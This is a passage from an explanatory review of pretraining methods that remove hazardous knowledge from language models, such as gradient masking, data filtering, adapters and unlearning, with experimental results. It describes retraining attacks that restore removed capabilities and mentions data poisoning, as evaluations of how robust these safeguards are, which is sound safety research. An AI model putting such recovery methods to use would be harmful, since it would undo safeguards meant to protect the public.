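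Roland and colleagues again compared five configurations: the core alone, and the core with each of four domains. The table gives the average compute ratios. MaxEnt is the example of post-hoc unlearning, and the adapters are a rival method that adds the restricted domains to a filtered model.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 5 runs |
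| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1 run |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1 run |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 1 run |

On forget text, GRAM was almost as weak as the filtered models, which had never trained on it. Its core ratio was slightly lower than theirs, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. MaxEnt had the lowest forget ratio, below even the filtered models', which suggests damage as well as forgetting. Retraining restored most of the capability MaxEnt had removed.

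The comparison between GRAM and filtering on the domains that the model should keep is unfair to filtering. GRAM scored much higher, but filtering itself is unlikely to be the cause of the filtered models' low score. Both methods lacked the baseline's mixed updates, which help on small domains, but only GRAM's training made up for this by repeating the restricted text. GRAM also trained on all four domains, and training on one may have improved performance on another.

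The forget ratio also varies widely between topics. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Almost no Lisp ability remained, but the model still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did after three-quarters of its training. Lisp's odd syntax appears nowhere else in the data, whereas cybersecurity papers share much of their language, mathematics and computing with text in the core. The filtered model in the same configuration had almost the same average, so the remaining ability probably comes mostly from the core data. For a developer worried about cyberattacks, 0.76 is more relevant than the average of 0.54, and neither GRAM nor filtering seems able to lower it much with this data.

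In a few sentences, Roland and colleagues marked the words whose loss rose most when they switched a module off. In a sentence about the herpes virus, these included "latency" and "viral", while the loss on grammar words barely changed. The modules hold what is specific to a domain, and the core supplies the rest. The researchers picked the sentences to illustrate this, but the pattern fits the ratios.

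The fivefold saving comes from counting configurations. Five filtered models need five training runs, while one GRAM run covers all five configurations. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers estimated the computation of a run as

computation ≈ training tokens × active parameters

and shortened GRAM's training so that its total matched the baseline's. A module adds only 49 million parameters and is off for most batches, so the adjustment is small. With all four modules in place, the MLPs take up 40% more memory, but no more than 10% of extra MLP parameters are active when a single module is on.

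The saving disappears if the developer wants only one model, without any of the restricted domains, because filtering then also needs only one run. It adds no parameters and requires no changes to the training software. GRAM's economic advantage depends on serving several kinds of user from one model.

### Adapters on a filtered model

GRAM's strongest rival in these experiments is simpler. The developer trains a model on the core data alone, freezes its weights, and then trains a small add-on for each restricted domain. The add-on is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a common tool for fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W untouched and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it:

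W′ = W + B · A

In the 800-million-parameter model, W had 1,600 × 6,400 weights, about 10.2 million. Roland and colleagues used adapters of rank 128, so B was 1,600 × 128 and A was 128 × 6,400, about 1 million weights in total. Training changed only A and B. Each of the two matrices in an MLP had its own pair, which made an adapter as large as a GRAM module.

With full labels, the adapters did about as well as GRAM. They removed slightly more, and scored slightly higher on retain and slightly lower on core, though the retain and core differences are within the margin of error. They also give the developer a firmer guarantee, because removing the adapter leaves a filtered model, whose weights were never trained on the restricted text. GRAM's core learns from half of the restricted batches.

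Adapters have limited capacity, and the experiment suited them in some respects because each had to learn from only 40 million tokens, seen once or twice. The researchers warn that adapters may fall behind when a domain has more data or needs longer training.

The story experiment gives some support to this warning. The adapter method scored only 0.84 on core, compared with 0.94 for GRAM. The four restricted topics made up roughly a twelfth of the stories, and for every batch of restricted text the adapters also trained on two batches of core text. Fine-tuning therefore took up roughly a quarter of the training budget, leaving about three quarters for the base model. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, fine-tuning took up only two or three per cent. Fine-tuning a complete copy of the model for each topic, instead of an adapter, gave a retain ratio of 1.03 on the stories but a core ratio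 of just 0.87. The developer would also have to store every copy.

As with GRAM, the kind of add-on mattered little. In a test on models with 100 million parameters, small MLPs trained on top of a filtered model did about as well as low-rank adapters. The difference between the two methods is therefore whether the model trains on the restricted text during the main training run or after it.

Roland and colleagues saw this difference when they switched on all four add-ons at once. The table gives the ratios they measured on core text and on virology.

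| Active add-ons | GRAM, core | GRAM, virology | Adapters, core | Adapters, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology only | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Using GRAM's modules together reduced performance slightly, while combining the adapters reduced it a lot. Neither method had trained with all its add-ons active, but GRAM's core sometimes trained with a random module switched on, which may have made its parts more compatible. Each adapter trained alone on the frozen model, so it never adjusted to the changes that the other three would make to the same weights. This weakness doesn't matter to a developer who needs only one domain at a time.

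GRAM also has an advantage over adapters when labels are missing, because an adapter cannot remove what the base model learned from restricted text that slipped into its training. With complete labels and one domain per user, these experiments give a developer little reason to prefer gradient masking to filtering followed by adapters. Roland and colleagues call their adapter method a strong baseline and say that two isolated experiments cannot establish GRAM's advantages in general.

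### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

A method that works on a small model might fail on a large one, so Roland and colleagues repeated the dual-use experiment at seven model sizes. They increased the training text with model size, from about 1 billion tokens to about 100 billion, and kept the restricted data at 1% of the core data. At each size, they compared GRAM and the adapters with one filtered model, trained on the core data and virology, so the forget ratios they report, given below, are averages over cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

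| Parameters | Forget: filtering | Forget: GRAM | Forget: adapters | Core: GRAM | Retain: GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 100 million | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
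| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.51 |

Removal grew stronger with model size under all three methods, while performance on core text held up. The trend therefore comes from leaving domain text out of the shared weights, not from anything specific to GRAM. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works in general, which it can learn from the core data, while a larger model also learns what is specific to each domain, which it can't do without the domain text.

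In this series, GRAM kept up with filtering. Its forget ratio was 0.04 higher than filtering's at 50 million parameters and practically equal at 5 billion. The figures up to 800 million parameters are averages over three runs, but those for the two largest sizes come from a single run of each method, so differences of 0.01 there mean little. The downward trend, however, is already clear from the five smaller sizes.

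GRAM's retain ratio of 1.51 at 5 billion parameters is an anomaly. Taken literally, it would mean that the model learned virology as well as the baseline would have with about 1.5 times as much training. Roland and colleagues attribute it to introducing mixed updates at this size without reducing the extra repetition that had made up for the lack of mixing in smaller models. They believe that GRAM with mixing doesn't need the extra repetition and would score about the same as filtering without it, but they did not rerun the experiment to check.

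Forget ratios fall as models grow, but Roland and colleagues say that the larger models are still better in absolute terms at the capabilities they were supposed to lose. Each ratio compares a model with a baseline of its own size, and the larger baselines are much more capable in the restricted domains. At 50 million parameters, GRAM with the modules off matched a model of the same size trained on about 0.7 billion tokens (70% of its baseline's run). At 5 billion parameters, it matched one trained on about 42 billion tokens, which takes some 6,000 times as much computation, measured as tokens times parameters.

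The ratio is useful for judging whether removal keeps pace with what a model of a given size could have learned. But how dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, and a large model with its cybersecurity module deleted may still be more useful to an attacker than a small one trained on everything. These experiments cannot show at what point such a model would become dangerous.

### Loss, size and choice of domain

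The biggest gap in this evidence is that neither study tested the models on hazardous tasks. Both measured only how well the models predict text. Loss usually tracks performance on practical tasks, but a developer cannot tell from a compute ratio of 0.5 whether a model could troubleshoot a laboratory protocol. There is no direct test of harmful capabilities for SGTM or GRAM, but there is one for data filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch without text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The models' accuracy on tests of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing.

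The models are also small. Even GRAM's largest, with 5 billion parameters, is far smaller than current commercial systems. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it fine-tuned existing models, so its results don't show how well the method separates knowledge during a full training run. Both training studies also used ordinary transformers, whereas many commercial developers now use mixtures of experts. And they tested models straight after the main training run, before the instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this later training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

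The domains stand in for hazardous ones, some more closely than others. Alien stories and Lisp are convenient because they are easy to label and recognise. Wikipedia's biology is mostly harmless and makes up nearly 4% of the text, probably a much larger share than dangerous material does in a commercial training set. The virology and cybersecurity papers come closest to the real concern, but they are published research and cover whole fields, whereas a developer would want to remove only a narrow, dangerous part.

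That narrow part may be the hardest to isolate. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's summary of the GRAM work it collaborated on, says that some dual-use skills may overlap too closely with ordinary knowledge for any technique to separate them. The results already suggest this. In both studies, the subjects that shared most with the retained text were the hardest to remove completely without losing other knowledge. Lisp was removed cleanly, while most of the baseline's progress on cybersecurity remained. On Wikipedia, removing biology also removed some of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry, even under the weak filter.

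## Training experiments with missing labels

With complete labels, filtering removes a subject about as well as gradient masking does, so masking is mainly useful to a developer who wants several versions of one model. But real labels are incomplete, and some hazardous documents go unlabelled. A filtered model learns from these documents as from any other text, and everything it learns stays in the weights. Under gradient masking, the removable parameters are also active on these documents and may learn much of their content, which the developer can then delete. Whether masking is worth using instead of filtering depends on how much those parameters learn.

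### The errors a classifier makes

Shilov and colleagues report that a classifier for hazardous biology built by O'Brien and colleagues flags 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision). If a developer used such a classifier to filter a million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous, it would flag 9,800 of the hazardous ones and miss 200. It would flag about 22,300 documents in total, so the developer would also throw away about 12,500 harmless ones, many of them probably good biology.

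Two hundred missed documents could matter, because a model can learn from very little. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French in 2019 from short French phrases scattered through English documents. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training text. The number of examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents, a larger model needs a more accurate filter for the same protection.

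### Forest stories with some labels missing

Cloud and colleagues tested ERA with missing labels on their small model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was stories about forests and trees. They labelled only a random part of this set and treated the remaining forest stories as retain data, both for ERA and for the methods they compared it with. The test stories always had correct labels.

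ERA raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did at every labelling level below 100%. According to the online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, the loss rose by about 0.5 under ERA and about 0.3 under filtering when half the forest stories were labelled. When a quarter were labelled, it rose by about 0.25 under ERA and about 0.15 under filtering.

ERA also made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, in proportion to how much text the researchers routed. Part of its lead on forest stories may come from this general damage, since a model that is worse at all stories is also worse at stories about forests. A commenter on the essay argues that developers of leading models care most about performance and would therefore still choose filtering. The commenter's main argument for masking is that partial labels are much easier to get than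 the thorough labels that safe filtering requires.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues designed a cleaner test for SGTM. They had a language model translate a collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions, with the Spanish stories as the forget set. Because the two languages are easy to tell apart, the researchers knew every true label and could choose how many to hide. In each block, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons.

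When the filter missed even a few Spanish stories, the model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly. Under SGTM, this loss declined much more slowly as more labels went missing. The 2024 version of gradient routing was also more robust to missing labels than filtering, but SGTM had a higher Spanish loss and a lower English loss than the older method at every rate of missing labels.

With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, SGTM ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Its English was slightly worse than that of the model trained with the 99% filter, and about as good as that model's English after 80% of its training. The 80% figure understates the extra computation SGTM used. The stories came to 466 million tokens in English and 718 million in Spanish, and each model made one pass over its training text, so the filtered model processed about 473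 million tokens and SGTM nearly 1.2 billion. The difference in computation would be far smaller for a subject that makes up 1% of the text instead of 60%.

The researchers also varied both kinds of error together. They correctly labelled anywhere from none to all of the Spanish stories as forget data, and wrongly gave the same label to a varying share of the English stories. A tenth of the English stories always kept a correct retain label. SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model whenever the classifier missed any Spanish, and the difference was largest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of it. SGTM performed worse than the filtered model in English in most combinations of the two error rates, but this gap shrank as the classifier got worse.

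A classifier like the one for hazardous biology would count as good on this grid. In the example of a million documents, it finds 98% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags only 1.3% of the harmless ones, a low rate because there are so many harmless documents. With such a classifier, a developer would be in the region where SGTM reduces general performance the most and where its lead in removal is below its maximum.

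### Leakage

To measure how much Spanish reached the parameters that stay in the model, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus a growing amount of Spanish. This gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens in training to the loss on Spanish. For each SGTM model, they looked up how many tokens would give an ordinary model the same loss, and divided:

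leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because the model learns from every token the filter misses.

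The 965,000 tokens are 0.13% of all the Spanish text, so SGTM with labels for 80% of the Spanish text removed the model's Spanish ability about as well as a filter that caught 99.87% of that text. The 64-million-parameter model's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 across runs with up to 40% of the labels missing.

A filter needs a classifier with high recall, which means discarding more text. When gradient masking has low leakage, missed documents do little harm, so the developer can raise the classifier's threshold, label only the clearest cases as forget data and leave the doubtful ones unlabelled. Harmless text wrongly labelled as forget data is still lost, because under SGTM it trains only the parameters that are later removed.

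The leakage value of 0.007 may be too low. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage without the calibration of output scores they used in their other experiments, to simplify the comparison between model sizes. Without calibration, a model appears to know less Spanish than it does, which makes its leakage look smaller. But the calibrated losses also fell slowly as more labels went missing, so the lack of calibration probably does not fully explain the low leakage.

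The researchers compared models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and the larger models leaked less at every rate of missing labels. Leakage fell even though the removable part stayed at one head and 64 neurons per block, which reduced the share of neurons set aside from 12.5% in the smallest model to 3.1% in the largest. If the trend continued, masking would become safer with scale while filtering became harder. But even the largest of these models is tiny, and it trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the total amount of Spanish that leaked may not have fallen even though the share did.

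### Half the labels in four dual-use domains

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on more realistic text, with a 400-million-parameter model and the virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp data from their main experiment. They removed half of the labels, including half of those on the ordinary text. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as core data, while GRAM used it to train the core and all four modules.

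With all modules off, GRAM had a forget ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On core text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering scored 0.99. Each method had three runs, and the forget ratios were uncertain by about 0.01. In the scaling experiments, filtering with all the labels had a forget ratio of 0.50 at this size on three of the four domains, so GRAM with half the labels was probably much closer to filtering with all the labels than to filtering with half.

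The adapters had matched GRAM when the labels were complete, but they did no better than filtering when some were missing, because their base model had already learned from the unlabelled papers.

Roland and colleagues had to redesign GRAM for it to perform well with missing labels. They made the core slightly smaller and cut each module from 10% of the baseline's MLP to 1.25%. They do not explain why the original sizes failed. One possible reason is that all four modules were active on half of the ordinary text, so large modules could have learned things that the core needs after the modules are removed. The essay on gradient routing warns that if the removable part is too small, knowledge meant for it will end up in the rest of the network. The right size therefore seems to depend on how much of the data has labels, and a developer would have to find it by experiment.

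### Absorption

Why would unlabelled text train the removable parameters, when nothing directs it there? Cloud and colleagues explain this absorption in three steps:

1. Routing the labelled text creates features in the removable part that are useful for the whole subject.
2. These features also help to predict unlabelled text on the subject, which lowers the error on that text.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

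In the four-weight network used earlier to compare masks, one update without a mask on a forget example with a target of 1 raised the kept path's output from 0.25 to 0.36. If labelled examples had already trained the forget path to output 0.75, the two paths would add up to 1. The error would then be zero, so an unlabelled copy of the example would change no weights.

If this account is right, absorption should fail when the removable part doesn't help predict unlabelled text. This is the case in DEMix, whose forget expert is never active on unlabelled text. When Cloud and colleagues deleted that expert in the forest-story experiment, the model got better at forest stories at every level of labelling except 100%. The retain expert had learned from far more text, including many forest stories, and now made the predictions. This fits the hypothesis, although DEMix differs from ERA in other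 ways, such as having no MLP shared by all the stories.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of a bilingual SGTM model. They ran test stories through the model as if the stories had no labels, with every parameter active and no masks. For each story, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters, separately for the removable and kept parts. This ratio measures how strongly the story would change each part relative to that part's size.

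Spanish stories changed the removable part more than the kept part, and English stories did the reverse. The removable part also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. Absorption predicts both results. But the kept part received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly stronger from English. If the removable part had already supplied what the model needs for Spanish, the kept part should have had little left to learn from Spanish stories.

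Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size. A Spanish story could change the kept parameters substantially without teaching them much Spanish, for example by improving how they handle plots and characters. That would explain why leakage was low despite the gradients, but the researchers did not test this explanation. They also measured the gradients on a model trained with perfect labels. When labels are missing, unlabelled Spanish arrives from the first step, before the removable part has specialised, and the kept parameters may learn most of their Spanish then.

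A commenter on the essay raised a related worry that gradients passing back through the removable weights could teach earlier layers the same knowledge. SGTM prevents this for labelled text but not for unlabelled text. The small leakage figure for the bilingual models includes anything the earlier layers learned this way, so this effect was also small.

Roland and colleagues also attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, but they call this a hypothesis and list investigating it directly as an open question. Another possible explanation is that the core learned a good deal from the unlabelled virology papers but relied on the module to use it. Deleting the module would then raise the loss even though some of the knowledge was still in the core. A loss measured straight after the deletion cannot distinguish this from absorption.

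### Filtering single tokens

Supporters of filtering can reply that poor labels can be improved. The strongest evidence for this comes from Rathi and Radford's token filter. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

The first experiments compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, and removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model whose medical tokens had been replaced with a placeholder predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the models spanned only about two orders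 of magnitude in computation, but the gap between the two filters is too large for extrapolation to explain.

Rathi and Radford also tested what the models could do. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. The studies of SGTM and GRAM report no results of this kind.

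Labelling every token by hand is impossible, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover phrases as well as keywords. They used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, and applied it to the full training set. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

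The classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. Raising the error rate slightly above 11% made the filter much less effective, and further increases had progressively smaller effects. Shilov and colleagues saw the same pattern with Spanish, where the first few missed stories had the largest effect.

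Rathi and Radford offer two remedies. The first is to lower the filter's threshold until it removes nearly all the medical text, along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left, although the more aggressive filters made models of a given size worse at everything. The second is to train a strong classifier on the labels of a weak one. The strong classifier became more accurate than the weak one at classifying tokens, but less accurate at classifying whole documents.

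The essay on gradient routing suggests that people who write hazardous documents should mark them with a standard string of characters, one for each kind of danger. Fewer hazardous documents would then go unlabeled, but this would help filtering as much as masking.

Token labels weaken the case for masking but don't settle it. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses, and that some influential text may contain no obvious medical knowledge for a classifier to find. They mention gradient routing as a possible way to use weak labels. Developers can also combine token labels with masking, since they can route single tokens as easily as filter them, and ERA did this in 2024. None of these studies compares masking with a token filter, or tests masking with labels as good as Rathi and Radford's.

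### Random and systematic errors

In all three masking experiments, the researchers hid labels at random. This is the easiest case for absorption. If half the virology papers have labels, almost every unlabelled paper closely resembles some labelled ones, and the features that the module learned from those will fit it well.

Real classifiers make systematic errors. They are more likely to miss a hazardous paragraph in an otherwise harmless document, or a text with unusual vocabulary. Suppose a classifier recognised every Spanish story about animals and none about ships. The removable part would learn Spanish grammar and the names of animals. Unlabelled stories about ships could use that grammar, but the words for sails and anchors would be new to the whole network, and much of that vocabulary could end up in the kept parameters. With weapons, the classifier might miss the most dangerous subtopic.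 A developer could test this by hiding every label on one subtopic, but none of the three experiments did. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* contrasts the random label noise of earlier work with the systematic blind spots of its own monitors.

Some evidence comes from experiments in which the missing labels followed a pattern. On Wikipedia, the unlabeled biology was inside articles on other subjects, and SGTM removed slightly more of the model's biology knowledge than either filter. Cloud and colleagues used an even narrower set of labels for their virology model, just 20 tokens. After the deletion, the repair on ordinary text and a short retraining on two virology examples, the model's loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. With the 20 tokens excluded from the measurement, the increase on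 virology text was 0.171, so the effect had spread well beyond the routed tokens. But an increase of this size leaves most of the model's ability to predict virology text intact, and the researchers didn't train a filtered model with the same 20 labels for comparison.

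## How fast removed knowledge returns under retraining

A retraining test helps researchers tell whether an intervention has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. They fine-tune the model on some of the missing material and record how much of its performance returns and how quickly. The test also imitates an attack on a model whose weights are public.

### Why suppressed knowledge comes back quickly

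Two very small models can show what the test detects. Each answers two unrelated questions, and its output for question i is g · kᵢ, where the weight kᵢ is used only for that question and the weight g is used for both. The correct output is 1 for both questions.

The first model learned both answers, so k₁ and k₂ are 1, but an unlearning method then lowered g to 0.1. The second model never learned the answers. Its k₁ and k₂ are 0.1, and its g is 1. Both models output 0.1 for both questions, so nobody could tell them apart by asking them those questions.

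An attacker trains each model for one step on question 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5. The error is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. In the suppressed model, the derivative of the loss with respect to g is −0.9 · 1, so g rises from 0.1 to 0.55, while k₁ rises only from 1 to 1.045. In the untaught model the starting values of the two weights are swapped, so k₁ rises to 0.55 and g to 1.045.

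| Model | Question 1 before | Question 1 after | Question 2 before | Question 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Never taught | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The suppressed model regained much of its answer to question 2 without any training on that question, because the attacker had already repaired the weight that both answers need. The untaught model has to learn each answer separately. When thousands of facts depend on a few damaged weights, a little training can restore a whole subject.

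However, both models improved equally on question 1, so fast learning of the retraining material is weak evidence that removed knowledge has returned. A good test must separate recovery from new learning. Researchers can give the same retraining to a filtered model, which shows how fast a model learns the subject when it has never been trained on it. Or they can test the model only on facts that it could not have learned from the retraining material.

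### Recovering facts the attacker did not supply

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divided facts that a model should have lost through unlearning into two groups, so that knowing one group would not help anyone guess the other. They fine-tuned the model on the first group and tested it on the second. If unlearning had removed the facts, this training should not have helped the model with the second group.

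For knowledge from the models' original training, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. For example, a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly before unlearning would return to about 53%. The tested methods, including RMU, had therefore mostly suppressed the facts rather than removed them.

Deeb and Roger also found that tests using facts taught by fine-tuning may make an unlearning method look more robust than it is against knowledge from the original training. TOFU results therefore call for caution, because a model can learn about the benchmark's invented authors only through fine-tuning. The 88% figure applies only to the methods of 2024, but Deeb and Roger's design remains the most direct way to test whether the weights still hold a fact.

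### Filtering at 6.9 billion parameters

*Deep Ignorance* provides the main evidence on how well filtering withstands retraining in larger models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted these attacks substantially, and outperformed existing safeguards added after training by more than an order of magnitude. Those safeguards included circuit breaking, which, like RMU, redirects a model's internal activations on harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

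This result is more useful to a developer than one from perfect labels, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered with keywords and a classifier, which both make errors. Any hazardous text the filter missed did not make it easy for the attacker to restore the removed knowledge.

The filtered models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of attack text, but that is about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training. A filtered model can still learn the missing subject if someone supplies enough text and computation. Roland and colleagues cite both this study and Deeb and Roger when they warn that even filtered models should partly recover under a much larger attack. The realistic target for masking is therefore a model that relearns as slowly as a filtered one.

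### How much biology it took to undo SGTM

Shilov and colleagues applied this standard to their Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until its biology loss matched the baseline's. Each step contained about 260,000 biology tokens. To represent post-hoc unlearning, they applied RMU to the baseline and retrained the resulting model in the same way.

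| Model | Steps to the baseline's biology loss | Biology tokens used | Share of the baseline's own biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 7% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 45% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 49% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 49% |

The last column is an estimate. The dataset has 3.7 billion tokens, and 3.7% of them, or about 137 million, are biology. The original training ran for 9,689 steps, each with 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 5.1 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 passes through the data, so the baseline was trained on about 188 million biology tokens.

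Relearning biology took seven times as long after SGTM as after RMU. To restore the SGTM model's knowledge of biology, an attacker would need text equal to about two thirds of the biology articles in the training data, and 3.6% as many steps as the original training run. This is a modest obstacle for biology, since Wikipedia is public, but it would be a greater one for a subject with little available text.

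The filtered models also caught up with the baseline after training on about half as much biology text as the baseline had. Their earlier training on English and some neighbouring science let them learn biology faster than a new network could, so catching up on half the text does not mean they had retained the other half. The weakly filtered model had also been trained on biology inside articles with other labels. RMU's 7% is too far below these figures for prior training on English to explain.

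The gap between 325 and 350 steps means much less. All the reported counts are multiples of 25, so the researchers may have measured the loss only every 25 steps, in which case the two results are one measurement apart.

### Whether SGTM was merely a weaker learner

SGTM had a higher loss on general knowledge than either filtered model before retraining began. A generally weaker model might relearn biology more slowly, which would make the removal look more thorough than it was.

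Shilov and colleagues checked this by retraining earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from step 8,500 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. Both checkpoints were slightly worse than SGTM on general knowledge. In this test, SGTM took about as many steps as the weakly filtered model to reach the baseline's biology loss. It kept an advantage over the strictly filtered model for only about the first 100 steps, compared with 150 in the original test.

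General weakness therefore does not explain why SGTM's removal lasted 300 steps longer than RMU's. But the control supports a more modest claim than the first test seemed to, that SGTM relearns biology about as slowly as a model trained without the articles labelled as biology. It appeared to match the strict filter partly because its general knowledge was weaker.

The shape of the recovery is less favourable to SGTM, because its biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's before following the same course. Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that SGTM may have removed some biology knowledge only superficially, but that a substantial part was removed deeply enough to return slowly.

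The cause could be more harmless. Deleting parameters can make biological words far too improbable, and a few steps of training would correct this without restoring any facts. The biology loss would fall in either case, so this test cannot show whether an attacker has recovered knowledge or only corrected word frequencies. Deeb and Roger's design, which Shilov and colleagues did not use, could distinguish the two because it tests for particular facts.

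Their test may also have been hard on RMU. They ran the implementation by Li and colleagues for 250 steps, with four texts in each batch, and steered the activations at layer 7, the layer used for Zephyr-7B, which is about 27 times as large and has twice as many layers. They report only one set of settings, so RMU tuned for the small model might have lasted longer. Still, the result agrees with what Deeb and Roger found in larger models.

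### A less favourable result for ERA

Gradient masking did less well in its first retraining test. Cloud and colleagues retrained their small story models on 64 forest stories, at most 16,000 tokens in all, and measured the loss on other forest stories. They recorded the lowest loss each model reached during retraining, which favours the attacker.

With complete labels, RMU had the highest forest loss before retraining, but retraining on the 64 stories undid most of its effect. Filtering was the most robust to retraining. ERA had a higher forest loss than RMU after retraining, but its models were also worse at telling stories in general. When the researchers corrected for this damage, ERA was no more robust than RMU.

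Samples from similar models, trained on four times as many stories, show the damage clearly. Cloud and colleagues gave each model an opening about a big oak tree. The filtered model continued fluently but treated the oak as a person, and in one sample it named him Bob and sent him to a shop for thread. The ERA model produced broken sentences such as "Every day it would try to stories". Given an opening about a kind girl called Lily, the ERA model mostly wrote well, but it sometimes left out the noun where a tree should have been mentioned. In one story the characters found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy".

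Two features of ERA probably made it easier to undo than SGTM. Cloud and colleagues protected only the first five of the model's eight layers, so the other three learned from forest stories as usual. On words such as "tree", they also trained the original neurons in the protected layers at −0.75 times the normal learning rate. This amounts to gradient ascent, which trains those neurons to suppress the words, and retraining can reverse that suppression.

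The researchers also worried that, during training, the original neurons might push a routed word's probability down while the extra neurons pushed it up. Deleting the extra neurons would then expose the downward push and raise the forest loss, even if little knowledge had been removed. In preliminary measurements, however, ERA did worse than the filtered model on the unrouted words in forest stories and better on the routed ones. A simple penalty on a few words is therefore unlikely to explain the high loss, but the measurements do not show how much of the remaining difference would persist under a longer attack.

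Applying RMU to the finished ERA model made it more robust than either method did alone. Unlearning can therefore still help a developer who has already used masking, at least in a model of this size.

The ranking also changed when some labels were missing. At every level of labelling below 100%, ERA kept a larger increase in forest loss after retraining than filtering did. This weakens the doubt about absorption raised by GRAM's results with missing labels, though only for a small model and a small attack. If the remaining neurons had learned the unlabelled stories and only needed the deleted ones to use that knowledge, a little retraining should have brought it back. Shilov and colleagues did not retrain the bilingual models in which they measured leakage, so the doubt still applies to the very low leakage they reported.

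### The virology model

Cloud and colleagues retrained their larger virology model even less, for twenty steps on two virology documents, and again recorded the lowest loss it reached. That loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

After retraining, the model gave the correct next token in virology text about 17% less probability (geometric mean) than it had before the deletion, compared with about 3% less on ordinary text. Deleting the neurons had raised the virology loss by 1.69, and retraining reversed about nine tenths of that increase, so only a small part of the targeted effect survived.

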